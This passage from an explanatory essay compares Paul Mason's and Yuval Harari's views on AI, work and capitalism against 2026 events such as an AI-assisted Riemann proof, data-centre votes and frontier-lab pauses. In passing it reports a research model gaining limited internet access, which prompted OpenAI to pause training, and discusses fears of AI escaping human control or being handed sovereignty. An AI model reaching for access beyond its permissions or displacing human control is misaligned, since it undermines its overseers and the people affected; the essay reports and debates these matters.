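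Mason says ordinary people can begin with small acts of refusal, such as avoiding automated checkouts. He complained to Brooks about the ones at WH Smith, a British newsagent, that always try to sell the customer a Toblerone. He also cited a report that the sandwich chain Pret a Manger docked a whole shift's pay if a mystery shopper found one worker who didn't smile. He said customers should tell staff that they want to deal with them as human beings. On his website, he calls this a refusal to "perform" according to market routines, and compares people who have begun to resist with the pioneers of the labour movement.

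Maxwell finds this thin, and mocks Mason's advice that networked individuals should "find each other and act" as if a quick chat in the supermarket queue could overturn social hierarchies. Mason's answer, which he gave to Garcia, is that protest changes people, and that anyone who occupies a square gains a power that "never goes away" and can then bring others along. That may be true when people meet in a square and take a risk together, but it is less likely at a checkout, where a customer who chooses the human cashier usually acts alone and costs the shop very little.

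### Why the left, and who would act?

Mason thinks the left has to lead because it can offer an ideal of society to people who have lost faith in markets. If it doesn't, he told Garcia, it will lose to "a mixture of Mark Zuckerberg and Milo Yiannopoulos", the founder of Facebook and a far-right provocateur. He wants liberals as allies, but he told The Beaver that they hope to humanise neoliberalism, which he considers unworkable. Only the state can introduce a basic income, so he calls himself a radical social democrat and wants the left to use state power.

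Rogachevsky replies that governments Mason would call neoliberal have already reasserted control over technology. France under Emmanuel Macron banned mobile phones in state schools, and the European Union has fought for digital privacy and the "right to be forgotten". These examples show that a government can restrain technology companies without sharing Mason's philosophy, but not that it would break up the companies or take over their work, which are the distinctively left-wing parts of his programme.

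Critics on both sides object to his choice of people to carry it out. Mason believes that the industrial working class has lost its historic role to the "networked individual", the kind of educated, connected person who filled the squares in the 2011 protests. Taaffe, a leading figure in Britain's Trotskyist Socialist Party, agrees that AI could liberate humanity but thinks this requires socialism, which only an organised working class can win. Mason hopes that networked individuals will replace capitalism "consciously and gradually" by building islands of abundance inside it. Taaffe asks what the capitalists will do in the meantime, especially since Mason warns that they may turn to fascism. Rogachevsky, who wants no revolution at all, doubts that young people with laptops in fashionable coffee shops could form a revolutionary army.

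Mason told Brooks that the agent of change is "99% of human beings", who want change because they dislike the world as they find it. That is a large group, but people can dislike the same world and want opposite things, as Trump's voters and Mason's readers do. The P2P Foundation reviewer more usefully suggests that Mason could have called networked individuals a networked working class, since many of them work for wages in service industries. They would then share interests at work as well as the use of phones, and the movement would be less likely to end up led by its best-connected members.

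### Resisting machines while automating work

Eliane Glaser sees a tension between Mason's call for people to resist machines and his wish for machines to do most of their work. Mason answers that technology could free people from work, ignorance and much ill health, "but only if it remains under our control". He objects to machines that govern people, not to those that save labour, for example by washing dishes. This distinction removes the contradiction in principle, but some machines do both. An automated checkout saves labour and also nudges the customer, and it may be the first step towards the shorter working week that Mason hopes for.

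Mason (2021) held to this position in *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*, attacking the Labour politician Jon Cruddas and his allies for denouncing a "workless future powered by automation", which Mason considers the route to liberation. Rogachevsky calls a world without work or private property "absurd on its face", which is more a dismissal than an argument. The economist David Spencer gives a better reason for doubt in *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*. Marx and John Maynard Keynes also imagined that machines would greatly reduce work, but Spencer argues that capitalist society puts lasting barriers in the way of working less. Mason could accept this, since he wants to change that society, but it means that faster automation won't bring free time by itself.

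Mason's theory that humans are by nature makers who work for one another raises another difficulty, because they might lose something essential when machines do the making. Brooks asked him whether the loss of purposeful work would worsen depression and misogyny. Mason replied that people would fill their days with unpaid activity that could be more fulfilling, and that men in particular would have to rethink what being male means. This is consistent with Marx, who valued free activity rather than wage labour as such. Somebody who cooks for friends or writes a play is still making things for others. But a nurse or a builder also knows that other people depend on the work, and a hobby may not replace that.

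The end of work could also weaken the resistance Mason is counting on. The labour movement he admires had power because its members could stop production by striking. People living on a basic income would not have that power, and they would depend on whoever controlled the machines to keep paying them.

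## How do the forecast and the objection stand against AI in 2026?

Harari and Mason have both written about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and their politics have moved closer together. Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, rejects the dataist commandment to keep information flowing. According to Robinson's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari thinks it naive to expect more information to cure error. Printing presses spread stories of a satanic conspiracy across Europe, which fed two centuries of witch-hunts. Harari prefers systems that can correct their own mistakes, as science and democracy mostly can. He fears that a regime built on AI could stop anyone from exposing its actions, and he predicts a "data colonialism" in which whoever controls data rules the world. He draws the lesson "never summon powers you cannot control" from Goethe's poem about an apprentice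 who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, with rights to hold property, sue and speak freely, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). New Zealand has given this status to rivers and India to certain gods, but humans make the decisions for them, whereas an AI could soon run a bank account or a company by itself. *Homo Deus* had mentioned legal personhood as one way that algorithms might come to own wealth. At Davos Harari presented it as a choice that governments still had, though he warned that in ten years "somebody else will already have decided it for you."

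This brings Harari nearer to Mason's demand for human control, but further from Mason on what a machine is. Harari said that AI is an agent, not just a tool, while Mason prefers to call machines human tools. Harari compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, the half-legendary British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them. He finished by asking leaders how they would stop AI persons, but did not suggest a method or a change in who owns the systems.

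Mason's main subject is ownership. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, written in late 2025, he argues that the owners of AI will have more power than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years, and that they will have it "long before any machine out-thinks us". Information costs money to create but almost nothing to copy, so he wants society to reward its creators and then treat it as a public good.

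A year later, Mason's *Will AI kill capitalism?* (2026) described a wargame he had built about Britain's future. Its five factions are the state, established companies, workers, the American AI giants and China. Between now and 2060 they can try to coexist, ban corporate ownership of AI, or call a mass strike against it. Mason ran the game tens of thousands of times with chance variations, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and no run produced a stable capitalism by 2060. When the state stayed democratic, it nearly always sided with British business and workers against the American companies, even though that meant accepting second-rate AI. In many runs Britain became "post-capitalist".

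This ending is surprisingly fixed for an opponent of fatalism, although the game isn't strictly fatalistic, because the factions' choices affect what replaces capitalism. But repeating a simulation only reveals what follows from its rules. Mason used variables similar to those in Anthropic's scenarios for the American economy, and when the share of income going to wages collapses in his game, corporation tax is the state's only remaining revenue. Capitalism would probably be unstable under those conditions, but economists still disagree about whether that collapse will happen.

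### A proof without a mathematician's mind?

Harari's claim that intelligence is separating from consciousness has held up well. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

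Mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for more than a century and a half. At Davos, Harari said there was "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, and if they can't, even reasoning of this quality doesn't require feeling. But the proof can't show that Claude lacks consciousness, and a conscious mathematician took part in the work. The proof also doesn't support Harari's first principle, that animals are algorithms, because a machine can do what a mathematician does even if the mathematician isn't a machine.

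Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Google's task of advising a user to choose John over Paul is open-ended, because no program can confirm that the user would have been less happy with Paul. The proof therefore gives little evidence about whether AI will come to know people better than they know themselves.

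The proof does illustrate one of Harari's newer worries. He told the Davos audience that AI might build a financial system too complex for any human, leaving people like horses, which can see somebody trade them for gold coins but can't understand money. Nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines either. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed it too. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists had already objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding them. People can ask for shorter and clearer proofs, but that depends on somebody wanting them.

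### Advice and authority

Harari expected AI systems to begin as oracles, become agents and end as sovereigns. The first stage has arrived for most young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and a third had used it as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026).

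Asking for advice falls far short of obeying it. About 93 per cent of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so nearly all had somebody else to ask. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, which could mean that AI isolates people or that isolated people turn to AI. Harari also fears for children who talk mostly to AI from birth, which he called "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". The survey can't test this fear because even its youngest respondents were about 11 when ChatGPT came out.

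The idea of AI as sovereign also has supporters, including some people who build AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, November 2026). Axios stood by its report.

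Mason's theory that markets taught people to obey doesn't obviously explain the employees in the Axios report, who are highly paid experts with unusual bargaining power. Harari's view that people defer to what works fits them better.

Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. This is nearly the same as Mason's distinction between governing people and saving labour. Both are equally hard to apply, because an AI that allots hospital beds also decides who gets treated first. A promise to keep humans in charge also doesn't specify which humans. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite what they say about democracy.

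### Is there a useless class yet?

A New Statesman review said in April 2026 that AI agents were already "wiping out livelihoods and professions". The economic figures are much less dramatic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from AI spending and share prices, and don't show that AI is replacing workers.

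Single projects can look very different. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Yet even in software it is hard to tell how many jobs AI has removed. Demarty (2025), a Marxist who works in the industry, writes in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* that there are fewer junior positions. He blames much of the decline on the end of near-zero interest rates, after which technology companies cut jobs that never came back, but he still thinks many professional jobs are under threat.

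Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary too widely to settle much. Mason's 2026 article cites Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, whose highest estimate is that AI will raise productivity by 0.8 per cent over ten years. The Office also considers a scenario in which wages fall from 40 to 20 per cent of national income by 2075. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario for the United States, unemployment reaches 11 per cent by 2030. Job losses would match those of a severe recession, but 89 per cent of the workforce would still be employed.

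Mason cites Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who make an economic argument similar to Harari's. They reason that if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks humans can do and none for AI, output will keep growing while wages collapse. Other economists expect new kinds of work to appear, or people to move into services such as care for the elderly, where customers want a human. While these economists debate whether there will be jobs, the journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, is more concerned with what happens to people who keep theirs. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), Merchant describes a centuries-old power struggle in which employers use new technology to deskill and destabilise workers. On this account, which is closer to Mason's than to Harari's, workers can lose bargaining power well before they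 become useless, and unions and laws can resist this because employers choose to do it.

### Pauses, votes and two or three days

The events of 2026 can show whether human choices change the course of AI, though not whether those choices are free. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to.

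On 3 November, Americans in ten states also voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Harari feared that people would lose political power once armies and employers stopped needing them, but AI companies still need places to build, which gives towns leverage over them.

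Such choices may have little effect, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's 42-day delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals don't have to wait.

That estimate covers only what one company can do alone, so it is weak support for fatalism. Amodei has also proposed a law that would make every leading laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Harari's warnings might persuade one company to pause, but making all of them pause takes the kind of political force that Mason wants to organise.

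In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to Barack Obama, describes why nobody has yet used such force. The companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they are in a race with China. Each treats what the others will do as something it cannot change. Mason would recognise this as fatalism, though it depends on having a rival to point to rather than on a theory about algorithms or free will. By contrast, Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times insists in *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that people still control how automation will shape their lives.

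### The left's quarrel over whether AI works

Mason wants the left to lead this resistance, but critics now accuse much of the left of not believing in the technology. In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing writers had dismissed AI as a machine for guessing the next word. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI "spicy autocomplete". The linguist Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with three colleagues compared language models to parrots, holds that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning even in principle. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares liberals' and leftists' treatment of AI to the right's denial of climate change. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat complains of a similar detachment in *The left need sharper AI politics*.

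The Riemann proof shows that Bender's claim is little help in judging what AI can do. It doesn't refute her claim, because no achievement could refute a claim about what is possible in principle. Harari also doubts that AI has an inner life, but he doesn't expect the lack of one to protect anybody's job.

Some of the sceptics' political argument holds despite their mistake. A company can replace a good worker with a bad machine if the machine is cheap enough, and Doctorow expects this to happen. Sceptics can therefore consistently say both that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work, a combination Transformer finds odd. Doctorow also argues in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026) that workers still have a chance to shape what comes next.

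The greater risk is that people wait for the problem to go away. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, already slowing, would stall. AI shares did fall sharply on 5 November 2026, but the Riemann proof came 15 days later. Kagan-Kans offers less evidence that the left has lost any power by being dismissive. He notes that 44 per cent of Republican political consultants used AI daily at work, against 28 per cent of Democratic ones. The Democrats won the midterms anyway, and Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors feared the result would slow data centre construction. Voters can object to their water bills without having an opinion about machine intelligence, but they would need one to decide who should own AI or how to replace lost wages.

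Parts of the left have taken AI seriously for some time. Senator Bernie Sanders warns of its dangers, and Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should hold such power. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* raises a harder problem for socialists, which is that people discover what AI is for only after it is released. That makes it difficult for engineers to settle the ethics before they build it, as Mason wants them to.

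Mason has assumed since before ChatGPT that the machines would work, though he shares the sceptics' suspicion of the companies and expects the bubble to burst. In an article for his publisher, Mason (2019) wrote that "vast asymmetries of knowledge" had created vast asymmetries of power, and that people could very easily lose control of information as AI developed. His prediction that capitalism won't survive until 2060 depends on the machines working, but his plan to share information freely doesn't, and he says the plan needs no rapid advances in AI.
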